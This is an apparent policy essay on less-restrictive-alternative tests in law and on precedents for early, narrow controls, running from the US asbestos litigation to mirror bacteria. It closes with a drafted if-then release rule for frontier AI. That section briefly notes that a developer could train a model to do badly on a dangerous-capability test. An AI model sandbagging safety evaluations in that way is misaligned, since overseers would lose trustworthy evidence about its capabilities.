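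The justices held, five to four, that blocking on request was a less restrictive alternative and that the government had failed to prove it ineffective. Fewer than one household in two hundred had asked for it. The government took this as a sign that the system did not work, but the majority thought that parents might not know about it or might not care. The evidence supported either explanation, so the government, which had the burden of proof, lost. The dissenters replied that blocking on request was not an equally effective alternative because it did nothing for children whose parents paid no attention.

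The government could impose a ban in the antibiotics case despite uncertainty about the danger, but in the cable case, uncertainty about the lighter measure was enough for the court to strike down the law. A legislature acting before any harm has occurred usually faces both kinds of uncertainty. It may not know how dangerous the technology is, and it has even less evidence about how well a label or a safety standard would control it.

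### What a complaining country must show in trade law

The World Trade Organization (WTO) puts the burden of identifying a less restrictive alternative on the country that complains about a measure. Its agreement on food safety and animal and plant health, called the SPS Agreement, forbids measures that restrict trade more than necessary. Under article 5.6, the alternative must be reasonably available, given what is technically and economically feasible. It must also achieve the level of protection that the importing country has chosen and restrict trade significantly less.

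This burden decided part of a 1999 dispute over Japan's fruit imports. To keep out the codling moth, Japan made American exporters test their fumigation separately on each variety of fruit. A WTO panel thought exporters could instead measure how much fumigant each variety absorbed, which its own scientific experts had suggested. The Appellate Body, which hears appeals, rejected that part of the ruling because the United States had never argued for this alternative, and a panel cannot make the complaining country's case by finding a lighter measure itself.

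Japan still lost, because it had too little scientific evidence for its rule. It also could not rely on article 5.7, which lets a country act provisionally when scientific evidence is insufficient but requires it to look for more evidence and review the measure within a reasonable time. Japan had not done enough of either. Article 5.7 therefore permits something close to a temporary ban with a research programme.

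The EU's hormone ban also failed. It had been upheld in *Fedesa*, but the WTO's Appellate Body ruled against it in 1998 because the EU had not based it on a proper risk assessment. A measure can therefore pass a comparison with lighter alternatives and still fail for lack of evidence of danger.

In the asbestos dispute, which fell under the WTO's general trade rules, Canada argued that France could have allowed "controlled use", with strict precautions for workers, instead of banning asbestos. The Appellate Body rejected this argument in 2001. France had decided to halt the spread of asbestos disease, and controlled use would have let some of that spread continue, particularly among builders and people repairing their own homes. Countries may choose their own level of protection, so Canada could not win by proposing a less restrictive measure that protected people less.

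### How the test stopped the American asbestos ban

The US Congress wrote a similar test into the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 (TSCA). When the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) found that a chemical presented an unreasonable risk, it had to protect the public adequately using the "least burdensome requirements". The EPA's attempt to apply this test to asbestos went badly.

The EPA began work on asbestos in 1979, when doctors already knew that inhaled asbestos fibres cause lung cancer and mesothelioma, a cancer that usually starts in the lining of the lungs. A panel reviewed more than a hundred studies, and in 1989 the EPA ordered a three-stage ban on almost all asbestos products. It expected the ban to cost $450 million to $800 million and to save 202 lives, or 148 if it discounted future lives as economists discount future money.

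Manufacturers sued, and in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991) the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, sent the asbestos ban back to the EPA, chiefly because the agency had compared only two situations, the existing rules and a world without asbestos. The EPA had considered five versions of a ban, but they differed only in their dates. It had rejected labels and stricter workplace rules without calculating how many lives they would save or what they would cost. The EPA reasoned that no exposure was free of risk and that no other agency could control asbestos from manufacture to disposal. The judges answered that Congress had not asked for zero risk, and that a lighter measure could be adequate even if it left "somewhat more risk" than a ban.

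Brakes are an example of why the missing calculation mattered. The EPA credited its ban on brakes and similar products with saving about 102 lives. The manufacturers said stricter workplace controls could cut workers' exposure by up to 90 percent. If the controls achieved that full reduction, and deaths fell in proportion to exposure, they alone would have saved about 92 lives and the ban only ten more. The EPA may well have been right that employers would ignore the controls, but it had not estimated how often.

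The agency had also refused to study what people would use instead. The plastic pipe that would replace asbestos pipe is made with vinyl chloride, a human carcinogen. Old cars had brakes designed for asbestos, and engineers commissioned by the EPA were unsure that other materials would stop those cars as safely. The ban might therefore have prevented some cancers but caused some road deaths.

A single total for the whole ban also hid how much some parts of it would cost for each life saved. On average, the ban would cost between $2 million and $5 million per life. But the EPA expected the ban on asbestos pipe to save only about three lives, at a cost of $128 million to $227 million, or about 2 percent of the lives saved for 28 percent of the cost. The ban on asbestos shingles would cost even more per life, at least $72 million.

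The EPA had weakened its case by counting only the lives it would save in the first thirteen years. Asbestos diseases take decades to appear, and a twenty-year-old worker would have remained at risk for more than thirty years after the count ended. The agency asked the judges to treat the lives saved later as an unquantified benefit, but they refused to let that benefit outweigh such large quantified costs.

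Most of these were fair criticisms of a careless analysis, but the demand concerning lighter options was harder to meet. Before banning a product outright, the EPA had to calculate the costs and benefits of each lighter option, starting with the least burdensome, and show that none would do. Suppose a regulator wants to ban thirty uses of a chemical and has six lighter options for each. Examining the options one at a time takes 180 calculations, while examining every combination takes 63 for each use, or 1,890 in all. A manufacturer can challenge any of these calculations in court.

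The court's approach to substitutes was more workable. The EPA had to respond once somebody produced credible evidence that a particular substitute was dangerous, but it did not have to find and test every possible substitute. If the judges had treated lighter options the same way, the EPA would not have had to rule out options that nobody had seriously proposed. The manufacturers would still have had a strong case on brakes, because they had named workplace controls and put a figure on them.

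Another federal appeals court had already been more lenient under a different statute. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *Safe Bldg. Alliance v. EPA* (1988), the court upheld the EPA's rules on asbestos in schools, although the agency had not named one least burdensome response to each hazard.

### What happened to asbestos afterwards

A small part of the ban survived, covering flooring felt, several kinds of asbestos paper and any new use of asbestos. The Environmental Law Reporter (1992) reproduces a clarification that the government sought from the Fifth Circuit in November 1991 because the court had let the EPA ban products that companies no longer made. The ban on new uses was the most pre-emptive part of the rule and was cheap, because no factory had to close and no customer had to find a substitute. The atomic monopoly of 1946 was easy to defend at first for the same reason.

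The judges had invited the EPA to try again, and said they might accept a ban on asbestos brakes for new vehicles if the agency properly considered lighter options. But as Rothschild (2024) recounts, the EPA did not try again to prohibit the use of a chemical under TSCA, and the statute came to look like a dead letter. The statute's wording only partly explains this, because the agency could have repaired at least the stronger parts of its case. It had also spent ten years on a substance that everybody knew was deadly and had lost, so its officials could hardly expect to do better with a chemical whose dangers were less certain.

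American companies gave up most asbestos anyway. Their use fell from roughly 800,000 tonnes in 1973 to a few hundred tonnes a year by the early 2020s, largely because customers no longer wanted it and companies feared lawsuits. Liability shrank the market only after many workers had fallen ill. It also bankrupted some of the companies that owed them compensation, including Johns-Manville, the largest producer, in 1982.

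Congress removed the "least burdensome" requirement in June 2016. Under the amended Act, the EPA decides whether a chemical presents an unreasonable risk without considering costs. If the chemical does, the agency must regulate it enough that the risk is no longer unreasonable. When choosing the rule, the agency must consider costs and compare its proposal with at least one main alternative, but it need not prove that every lighter option would fail. Before a ban, it must consider, as far as practicable, whether substitutes will be available when the ban takes effect.

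The EPA chose asbestos as one of the first ten chemicals to review under the new rules. *The EPA's March to Ban Asbestos*, from the defence lawyers' association IADC, complained that expert witnesses for asbestos victims had influenced the review. In March 2024 the agency finally banned chrysotile, the only kind of asbestos that Americans still imported. It gave some chlorine manufacturers up to twelve years to convert their plants.

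Companies challenged this ban in the Fifth Circuit too. Business groups again cited *Corrosion Proof Fittings* in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Coalition Amicus Brief Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA* (2024). In June 2025 the EPA said it would reconsider the ban, but it dropped that plan a few weeks later.

The new ban came almost eight years after Congress removed the requirement, so the heavy burden of proof was only one cause of the delay. Scientific review, public comment and lawsuits take years however the law is worded. On the EPA's own figures, losing the 1989 ban led to at most about 200 additional deaths by 2000, though more in later decades. Other chemicals that the agency did not try to ban may have killed more people, but nobody has a reliable count of those deaths.

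### Montana's Right to Compute Act

Nine years after Congress dropped its test for chemicals, Montana adopted a stricter one for computing. Governor Greg Gianforte signed the law on April 16, 2025, according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom*, which describes the law's standard as strict scrutiny. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) applies to government restrictions on owning or using "computational resources" for lawful purposes, when they infringe the rights to property and free expression. Such restrictions must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling government interest. Computational resources include almost everything digital, from sensors and software to machine learning.

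The drafters made the search for alternatives part of the definition of a compelling interest, which is unusual. They defined such an interest as one of the highest order that the government cannot achieve "through less restrictive means". Suppose a county forbids a data centre to run at night because its fans keep people awake, and the owner shows that a wall would make it just as quiet. Under this definition, the county has no compelling interest in the ban, however much its residents value their sleep, and would have to require the wall instead.

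The Act also lists examples of compelling interests: fraud, harmful deepfakes, nuisances from data centres, and risk policies for critical infrastructure that AI controls. These are only examples, so a court could also accept preventing a catastrophe as a compelling interest. But the word "demonstrably" suggests the government must prove its case, which would be hard before any harm had occurred. The word "lawful" may also cause trouble. If the state made it a crime to train a certain kind of AI model, a court would have to decide whether training one was still a lawful purpose that the Act protected.

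The Act does less in practice than its wording suggests. It binds state and local government but does not affect federal law. It is also an ordinary statute, which a later Montana legislature could repeal or make an exception to, so it will probably restrain counties, towns and state agencies more than it restrains the legislature.

The legislature imposed one duty on AI itself, requiring anyone who lets certain AI systems control critical infrastructure to write a risk management policy. The bill's original title referred to "shutdown capabilities", which lawmakers replaced with this policy. The policy is easier to comply with but does not guarantee that anyone can turn off a failing system.

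The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a group of mostly conservative state legislators and businesses, has written a version of Montana's law for other states to copy. Its *Right to Compute Act* keeps Montana's test almost word for word but leaves out the duty to write a risk policy. Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US as Electricity Bills Skyrocket* reported similar bills in New Hampshire, Ohio and South Dakota, and a failed one in Idaho. New Hampshire's came closest of these to becoming the second such law, but Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* records that by June 2026 it had failed and gone to a study committee. Ohio's bill would keep the duty to write a risk policy, according to the Ohio Legislature's *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act*.

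### What decides the result

The two asbestos bans show how little the outcome may depend on the danger itself.

| Test | Who has to prove what | Level of protection | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU proportionality | The challenger must show that the measure is manifestly inappropriate | The political institutions choose it | Judges upheld the hormone and antibiotic bans |
| US strict scrutiny | The government must show that lighter means would not work | Judges decide what counts as effective enough | Judges struck down the cable rule |
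| WTO trade rules | The complaining country must show that a lighter measure would work as well | The regulating country chooses it | Tribunal upheld France's asbestos ban |
| TSCA before 2016 | The EPA had to show that each lighter option would fail | Adequate protection, with some risk left over | Judges struck down most of the US asbestos ban |

France could aim to end asbestos disease, whereas the EPA could aim only to make the risk reasonable. If the target is lower, more of the lighter instruments will reach it. A legislature that leaves its target vague leaves judges to choose it, and they may choose a lower one than the legislature intended.

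The outcome can also depend on who bears the burden of proof. If experts gave a lighter measure an even chance of working, a ban would probably survive at the WTO, where the complaining country has to prove its case, but fail under strict scrutiny, where the government does.

Courts have said less about when a lighter alternative must be available. In the cable case, blocking on request was already available, so nobody had to guess when it would start. A safety standard that exists only as a proposal is a much weaker alternative to a ban. The WTO's phrase "reasonably available" allows this argument, but a legislature would do better to put that deadline in the statute.

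Considering measures in combination can weaken or strengthen the case for a ban. The EPA rejected other agencies' controls partly because none covered the whole life of asbestos, but several together might have covered much more of it. A 2007 WTO dispute concerned Brazil's ban on imported retreaded tyres, which was meant to reduce tyre waste. Old tyres collect water in which mosquitoes breed, and they give off toxic smoke when they burn. The EU suggested better waste collection and disposal as alternatives to the ban. The WTO's Appellate Body rejected this argument, reasoning that Brazil already used several such measures alongside the ban and that replacing one part of the programme with another would weaken the whole. Brazil still lost the case because it had not applied the ban evenly to all countries.

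### Six questions, and a case to try them on

A legislature can keep what is useful in these tests without giving its regulator the EPA's impossible task. It needs answers to six questions.

1. Which harm should the law prevent, and how much of it?
2. By what date must the law be working?
3. Which lighter instruments could be working by then, alone or together?
4. How much of the harm would each prevent, allowing for what people would do instead?
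5. Who must prove that a lighter instrument is good enough, and how sure must they be?
6. Is the lightest instrument that passes worth what it costs?

The legislature could avoid the asbestos problem by dividing the burden in the fifth question. Officials would examine the obvious lighter options, and a company that preferred another would have to name it and produce credible evidence that it would work in time. Officials would then have to answer that evidence, but a best estimate would be enough. This would also give companies a reason to reveal what they know about their own products.

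Suppose a company plans to sell kits for filling party balloons with hydrogen, which is cheaper than helium but flammable. The kits will go on sale in ten months and have not yet hurt anybody. Officials expect the kits to cause 40 serious burns a year, based on fire tests. The government wants to prevent at least 80 percent of these burns.

| Instrument | Lead time | Burns prevented |
|---|---|---|
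| Warning label | 2 months | 30% |
| Limit on the size of the balloons | 8 months | 75% |
| Sale only to trained and licensed staff | 14 months | 90% |
| Ban on the kits | 3 months | 70% |

The ban would be less effective because some customers would switch to a more dangerous method. If one in ten made hydrogen at home from drain cleaner and kitchen foil, which is three times as dangerous as using a kit, 30 percent of the harm would remain (10% × 3) even if every shop obeyed the ban. Licensing would prevent the most burns but would start four months too late.

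Neither the label nor the size limit is enough alone, but together they would prevent 82.5 percent of the burns. The label would prevent 30 percent, and the size limit would prevent three quarters of the rest. This assumes the two work independently, which is plausible because a customer who ignores the label still gets a small balloon. Both would be ready by month eight. If the company proposed this combination and supplied fire tests to support it, officials who still wanted a ban would have to explain what was wrong with the tests.

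If the size limit prevented only 70 percent, the combination would prevent 79 percent and just miss the target. The government should still choose it over the ban, which restricts people more and prevents fewer burns. At the original figures, the label and size limit would prevent 33 serious burns a year. If they cost the company and its customers $1 million a year, each burn prevented would cost about $30,000, less than many hospitals would charge to treat one.

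## Precedents for lighter or narrower control: gene splicing, cloning and blinding lasers

Scientists and governments have made real choices like the one in the invented hydrogen balloon example. They restricted gene splicing in 1974, blinding laser weapons in 1995 and human cloning in 2001, in each case before the harm they feared had happened. None of these controls was nearly as restrictive as the state monopoly on atomic energy. A fourth case, mirror bacteria, is still unresolved because nobody has made any yet.

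### Recombinant DNA: a pause, then graded rules

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut a piece of DNA out of one organism and join it to DNA from another, producing recombinant DNA. To copy the new molecule they usually put it into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut and can exchange genes with bacteria that cause disease. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974), the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues warned that new genes might spread this way among people, animals and plants, with unpredictable effects. They admitted that they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk", since hardly anyone had done experiments on the danger.

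Berg's group asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. The first would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The second would join DNA from animal viruses, including cancer-causing ones, to DNA that copies itself. The group asked only for careful thought about work with other animal DNA, and it sought no limits on the rest of the field.

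Several laboratories were already planning such experiments, so only a measure that took effect almost immediately could have stopped them. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, many scientists protested the pause, but all observed it. It probably held because few laboratories had mastered the technique and anyone who broke the pause would soon have needed the signatories' good opinion to get a grant or publish a paper. A voluntary pause among hundreds of competing companies would have had neither advantage.

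The pause also came with a plan for ending it. Berg and colleagues asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, to pay for experiments on the hazards, and they called for an international meeting early the next year. About 150 scientists, along with some lawyers, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They agreed that most of the work should go ahead behind suitable barriers, that a few experiments were too dangerous for any existing laboratory, and that the rules should start strict and loosen as scientists learned more. According to the encyclopedia entry *Asilomar Conference*, the NIH modeled its later guidelines on these rules.

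The NIH issued those guidelines in June 1976 and prescribed two kinds of barrier for each experiment, depending on how dangerous it seemed. Physical containment ranged from P1, an ordinary laboratory where workers followed careful practices, to P4, a sealed suite with airlocks and closed cabinets, where workers showered on the way out. Biological containment meant using bacteria that would survive poorly outside the laboratory. Its three levels were EK1, a standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*; EK2, a strain so weak that no more than one cell in 100 million should keep the new DNA alive outside; and EK3, a strain whose weakness researchers had also confirmed in animals or people.

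A biologist who wanted to copy random pieces of frog DNA needed a P2 laboratory and an EK2 bacterium. Monkey DNA seemed more dangerous, because a virus hidden in it might infect people. The NIH therefore required either a P3 laboratory with an EK3 bacterium or a P4 laboratory with an EK2 bacterium, so a more secure laboratory could make up for a hardier bacterium. Both barriers mattered, because a millilitre of dense culture holds about a billion bacteria, and around ten might survive a spill even if the strain was EK2. The NIH forbade a few experiments altogether, such as splicing genes for the most powerful toxins.

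The guidelines came out 23 months after Berg's letter, which is quick for such detailed rules. The NIH needed no new statute, because it could attach conditions to its own grants. But a drug company that took no federal money could ignore the guidelines. In 1977 members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills, most of which would have extended the rules to everyone. None passed. Scientists lobbied against them, and legislators disagreed about whether cities and states could keep stricter rules of their own. Cambridge, Massachusetts, the home of Harvard and MIT, applied the NIH rules to all gene-splicing work in the city, whoever paid for it.

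Meanwhile the danger was starting to look smaller. In one series of tests, NIH scientists put the DNA of polyoma, a mouse virus that can cause tumours, into *E. coli* and gave the bacteria to mice. The mice almost never became infected with polyoma. This experiment was close to the second kind that Berg's group had asked people to postpone. The NIH began relaxing its rules in 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed only ordinary laboratory precautions.

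The rules did hinder some research in the meantime. In 1978 a Harvard team flew to a British military laboratory to work on the human insulin gene, because the guidelines required a P4 laboratory, and the experiment failed. But scientists gave up only two kinds of experiment for seven months, then worked under rules that were loosened as evidence came in. A statute passed in 1976 might have closed the gap for private companies, but Congress would have had to amend it each time the NIH learned something.

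The gap turned out to be harmless, though nobody could have been sure of that in 1976, and it still exists. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* notes that federal biosafety policy generally does not cover privately funded research, apart from work with certain listed organisms and toxins.

### Human cloning: a ban on one act

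In February 1997, scientists at the Roslin Institute in Scotland announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, by moving the nucleus of an adult cell into an egg. Governments feared that someone would try to clone a person. Many objected to this on moral grounds, and there was also evidence of physical danger. The Roslin team had produced only one lamb from 277 reconstructed eggs, and many animals cloned later died young or had serious defects.

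Britain's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority already licensed fertility clinics and research on embryos. The government had planned to prevent cloning by having the Authority refuse any application to do it. This lighter form of control failed on 15 November 2001, when the High Court held that the Authority's powers did not extend to embryos made by Dolly's method, according to the UK Government's notes on the legislation that followed.

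Nineteen days later, the UK's *Human Reproductive Cloning Act 2001* became law. It made placing in a woman a human embryo "created otherwise than by fertilisation" a crime punishable by up to ten years in prison. Parliament could move this fast because the government had already promised a ban and because a ban on one procedure needs no inspectors or technical standards.

Researchers could still make a cloned embryo in a dish and take stem cells from it. In January 2002 the Court of Appeal put such research back under the Authority's control by reversing the High Court's ruling, and in 2004 the Authority licensed a team in Newcastle to do it. Britain thus banned the birth of a clone but allowed the underlying research under licence. The ban was easy to enforce because implanting an embryo requires a clinic and a patient, and it stopped hardly anyone from doing something they wanted to do.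 Australia's *Prohibition of Human Cloning for Reproduction Act 2002*, as later amended, similarly bans placing a cloned embryo in a woman's body but lets scientists create one under licence.

A narrow ban can miss practices closely related to the one it forbids. The 2001 offence did not cover embryos created by fertilisation and then genetically altered. In 2008 the UK Parliament replaced it with a rule that allows only "permitted" embryos, which must come from fertilisation and have unaltered DNA. Clinics therefore cannot use any other kind of embryo unless the law changes. To soften this rule, Parliament let ministers make exceptions by regulation for treatments that prevent serious mitochondrial disease, and they did so in 2015.

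The United States never passed a national ban, although hardly any politician defended cloning babies. President Clinton barred federal money for it in 1997. The House of Representatives passed bills in 2001 and 2003 that would have outlawed all human cloning, including cloned embryos for research, but the Senate passed neither. Many senators would have accepted a ban like Britain's, which let scientists create cloned embryos but forbade anyone to implant them. Supporters of the wider ban refused because such a law would in effect have required the embryos' destruction, so neither ban became law.

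Some states filled part of the gap. California banned cloning a human being for five years from 1998 and later made the ban permanent, while Michigan banned cloning for research too. In December 2002 a company linked to a religious sect announced the birth of a cloned girl but never produced evidence. Nobody has confirmed a cloned baby anywhere, so it is hard to tell how much Britain's ban did to prevent cloning, given how difficult the procedure already was.

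### Blinding lasers: a definition that armies could accept

A strong laser beam destroys the retina and surgeons cannot repair it, so the effect of a blinding laser was clear without an experiment. It was uncertain whether armies would adopt such weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross, in a statement reproduced by the Acronym Institute, described lasers as small as an ordinary rifle that could blind people several kilometres away and were on the verge of large-scale production. Protective goggles were the obvious lighter remedy, but they block only the wavelengths they are designed for.

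The Red Cross wanted the rule to read "Blinding as a method of warfare is prohibited." Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* reports that the president of the negotiating conference offered a longer text that kept the same principle. Armies had a practical reason to resist a broad rule because they already used lasers to measure distances and guide bombs. Any of these lasers might blind a soldier who looked into the beam, and under a broad rule each such accident could have led to a war crime accusation.

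The delegates therefore settled on a narrower rule. The *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) forbids the use of laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness to the naked eye or to an eye with ordinary glasses. States must take all feasible precautions with their other lasers, but, as FAS points out, those lasers remain legal in combat even if they blind people by accident. The US Defense Department had adopted a policy in nearly the same words a few weeks earlier, so the treaty added little to the limits the United States had already accepted.

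The definition is narrow but hard to evade. It covers weapons whether blinding is their only combat function or one of several, so a manufacturer cannot make a blinding laser legal by adding another combat function. The protocol also forbids states from transferring these weapons to anyone, including armed groups. It does not forbid states from developing, making or keeping them, and it provides for no inspections.

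Governments adopted the protocol on 13 October 1995 (Doswald-Beck, 1996, *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*). It came into force on 30 July 1998, according to the United Nations treaty entry for the *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*, which lists 109 parties. Moving from adoption to force took 33 months, but Laser Focus World dates Sweden's first proposal to 1973, 25 years before the protocol became binding. The delay did little harm because armies were slow to develop the weapons.

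### Mirror bacteria: a case still undecided

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but life uses almost entirely one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be made entirely of the reversed forms. According to WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026), immune systems and the viruses that infect bacteria recognise natural bacteria but might not recognise a mirror one. It could then cause infections that few antibiotics would treat, and spread through soil and water with little to stop it.

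In December 2024, thirty-eight scientists urged that nobody create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence emerged that the organisms would not be extraordinarily dangerous. Some of the scientists had worked towards mirror life. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation had awarded $4 million to a team that hoped to build mirror cells, according to *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026). The thirty-eight scientists do not believe that anyone is still trying to create mirror life, which they think is 10 to 30 years away.

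The evidence is theoretical, and some experts doubt it. David Perrin, a biochemist quoted in BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, points out that short mirror molecules have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies. He also thinks that several common antibiotics would work and that chemists could make mirror versions of others. Computer simulations have suggested the opposite about antibiotics. Scientists can test much of this with mirror molecules, without building anything alive, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research group, is offering grants for this work. This favours waiting, because people can learn about the danger without taking the risk.

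Governments also lose little by holding off on mirror bacteria. Mirror molecules may make longer-lasting drugs, but WHO expects that chemists could make enough of them without the bacteria. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) contrasts mirror bacteria with nuclear weapons, which gave their owners a strategic advantage. Scientists in China, the United States and Europe have agreed that nobody should make mirror bacteria.

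Funders have acted first, as they did in 1976. Several American funders have refused to pay for attempts to create mirror life, while Britain's main public research funder has only added mirror biology to its list of research that could be misused. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July 2026, bars federal money for research that makes biological agents more dangerous, including, under a footnote, the creation of mirror organisms. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

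According to another footnote, only a statute could stop every American organisation from doing such research. A company without federal money is therefore as free as it was fifty years ago, although a university that takes federal money must now report dangerous research funded by private donors. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports that critics fear the policy will hinder preparation for future epidemics. Their complaint concerns research on ordinary germs, and it shows a drawback of including mirror organisms, which hardly anyone wants, in a much wider ban.

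The measure with the most support in 2026 is a moratorium on research that aims to create a mirror organism. UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a global one, and Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, calls it "a simple ask". It is harder to decide whether to stop any of the research that leads toward a mirror organism. The work usually considered for a halt is on the mirror ribosome, a reversed copy of the structure that assembles a cell's proteins. A mirror ribosome would bring mirror life closer, but it might also make useful mirror molecules cheaper to produce.

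A mirror-life law modelled on Britain's cloning law would make creating the organism a crime and leave every earlier step legal. But one breach of the cloning law would have produced one baby, while a single mirror bacterium could multiply until it was impossible to contain. For this reason Sebastian Oehm, a scientist who works on mirror proteins, argues against drawing the line "just before the final bad outcome". *A Firebreak for Mirror Life*, in Issues in Science and Technology, adds that some people will break any rule, and that society could not contain the result as it can with other technologies.

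Governments could choose a restriction between a ban on mirror organisms and a ban on mirror ribosomes. For example, they could forbid companies to sell stretches of mirror DNA long enough to form a large part of a genome, while still allowing the sale of short ones. Evans, Callender and colleagues (2025), in *Building Decision Points Into Research's Slipperiest Slopes*, prefer a series of points at which scientists and the public would decide whether to continue. This would allow more research, but it would work only if someone had the power to stop the research at each point.

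The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life*, published in March 2026, calls for a global forum to agree on such limits. The Carnegie Endowment's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group*, which has several Chinese members, is drafting recommendations. There may be less time than the estimate of 10 to 30 years suggests. If a treaty took as long as the laser protocol did from Sweden's first proposal to entry into force, it would take effect in about 2050, fifteen years after the earliest date in that estimate, and a limit on ribosomes would be needed even earlier than that date.

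### The cases compared

| | Recombinant DNA | Human cloning in Britain | Blinding lasers | Mirror bacteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear | New genes spreading disease, drug resistance or cancer | The birth of a cloned child | Armies blinding soldiers on purpose | Infections that natural defences cannot stop |
| Evidence at the time | Very little | Deaths and defects in cloned animals | Known injuries, and weapons close to production | Theory, simulations and tests on molecules |
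| Other options | Care alone, or a federal statute | Refusing licences, or banning all cloned embryos | Goggles, or a ban on all blinding | A global moratorium, DNA sales limits or a ban on mirror ribosomes |
| Choice | A pause, then graded conditions on grants | A criminal ban on one act | A ban on using or transferring one kind of weapon | So far, mainly refusals to fund |
| Time to take effect | At once for the pause, 23 months for the guidelines | 19 days after the court ruling | 33 months after adoption | About 4 months for the US funding policy |
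| Cost | Short delays and expensive laboratories | Almost nothing | A few abandoned weapons | Little, unless governments restrict mirror molecules or ribosomes |
| Gap | Private research | Embryos with altered genes | Making and keeping the weapons | Private research, and other countries |

### What quiet histories can prove

None of the three older fears came true, and people draw opposite lessons from that. A blog essay also titled *Mirror Life* says of earlier scares that "the disasters never arrived, but the benefits did", and concludes that banning mirror research would be a mistake. A supporter of early law could reply that precautions prevented the disasters, and we can't tell from the record who is right.

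Suppose each of three feared disasters had a 10 percent chance of happening without controls. There would still be a 73 percent chance that none of them happened (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), so the most likely result is no disaster, even when the dangers are well worth guarding against. The absence of disaster is also weak evidence that the controls worked. Someone who initially thought it equally likely that the controls removed all of the danger or none of it should, after three cases without a disaster, put the chance that they worked at 58 percent.

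The choice of cases adds to the problem, because writers on early control tend to pick bans that held, and bans hold most easily when few people want the forbidden thing. In 1899 governments at The Hague promised not to use projectiles whose sole object was to spread poisonous gas. Like the later ban on blinding lasers, this ban was narrow and came before the weapon had appeared in a major war. In April 1915 Germany released chlorine near Ypres from cylinders, which were not projectiles. A narrow definition helped governments agree on lasers, but it cannot explain why they kept the agreement. Military demand probably mattered more, since gas offered a possible way to break the deadlock on the Western Front, while armies had ways to disable a soldier without blinding lasers.

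A list of past scares also cannot include a catastrophe that left nobody to write it, so the absence of one from the list doesn't show that the risk was low.

Some lessons from these histories hold whether or not the dangers were real. Britain's Parliament passed its ban on human reproductive cloning in nineteen days, and the ban left stem cell research alone. Without a statute, the NIH could bind its own grant holders to its gene-splicing rules but not private companies.

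## Writing into the law when control starts and ends

The NIH wrote its own gene-splicing rules, so it was able to begin relaxing them after two years. A restriction in a statute normally stays in force until the legislature votes to remove it, whatever scientists learn. Legislators can avoid this by giving officials a power they may use only if a stated condition occurs, and by setting a date on which the law expires.

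Clauses that set when a control starts and ends can make even a severe law much less restrictive. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a danger will appear within ten years, and that engineers could deal with it during a two-year moratorium. If the legislature bans the activity immediately and never revisits the ban, people lose all ten years of the activity. If the moratorium starts only when the danger appears and ends two years later, they lose an average of 0.4 years (20% × 2).

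Real triggers are sometimes wrong. If this one went off in 90 percent of the cases where there was a real danger and 10 percent of the cases where there was none, the chance of a moratorium would be 26 percent (18% + 8%), and people would lose an average of 0.52 years, still far less than ten years. But nearly a third of the moratoriums would be false alarms, and there would be a 2 percent chance that the danger arrived without setting off the trigger.

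### An if-then rule, drafted

An if-then rule gives officials less choice than a standby power. Its restriction applies automatically once the trigger occurs, whereas under a standby power officials still decide whether to act. Below is a hypothetical if-then rule for frontier AI, in which "the Institute" is a government testing body.

> 1. Before a developer releases a frontier model, the Institute must have the model try twenty times to shut down a simulated electricity grid.
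> 2. If the model succeeds ten times or more, the developer may not release it to the public.
> 3. The restriction ends after 120 days, or sooner if the Institute finds that the developer's safeguards stop at least nineteen attempts in twenty.
> 4. The Institute may renew the restriction once, for 120 days, after it repeats the test and publishes the result. Only the legislature may extend it further.
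> 5. The developer may appeal to a court, which must rule within thirty days. The restriction stays in force during the appeal.
> 6. The Institute may change the simulation once a year. A change takes effect after sixty days unless the legislature rejects it.
> 7. This Act expires after five years.

The trigger is a test result, which the developer and the Institute can both check. A phrase such as "serious danger" would leave them to argue about whether the trigger had occurred. Twenty attempts are enough to separate clear cases. A model that would succeed 30 percent of the time in the long run has about a 5 percent chance of reaching ten successes, while one that would succeed 70 percent of the time has a 98 percent chance. Near 50 percent, the result depends mostly on chance, so a developer with a borderline model would have good reason to request more attempts.

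The rule stops the release of one model without restricting research. It also rewards a developer for finding a remedy quickly, as Anthropic did when its new filter ended the shutdown of Fable 5. The rule's main weakness is its reliance on the simulation. A model might fail to shut down the grid in the simulation and still help someone make a poison, and a dishonest developer could train a model to do badly on the test. The rule also would not prevent harm from a copy stolen before the model's release.

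The halt orders in the SAFE AI Act, one of the bills before Congress in 2026, belong to the same family of conditional controls.

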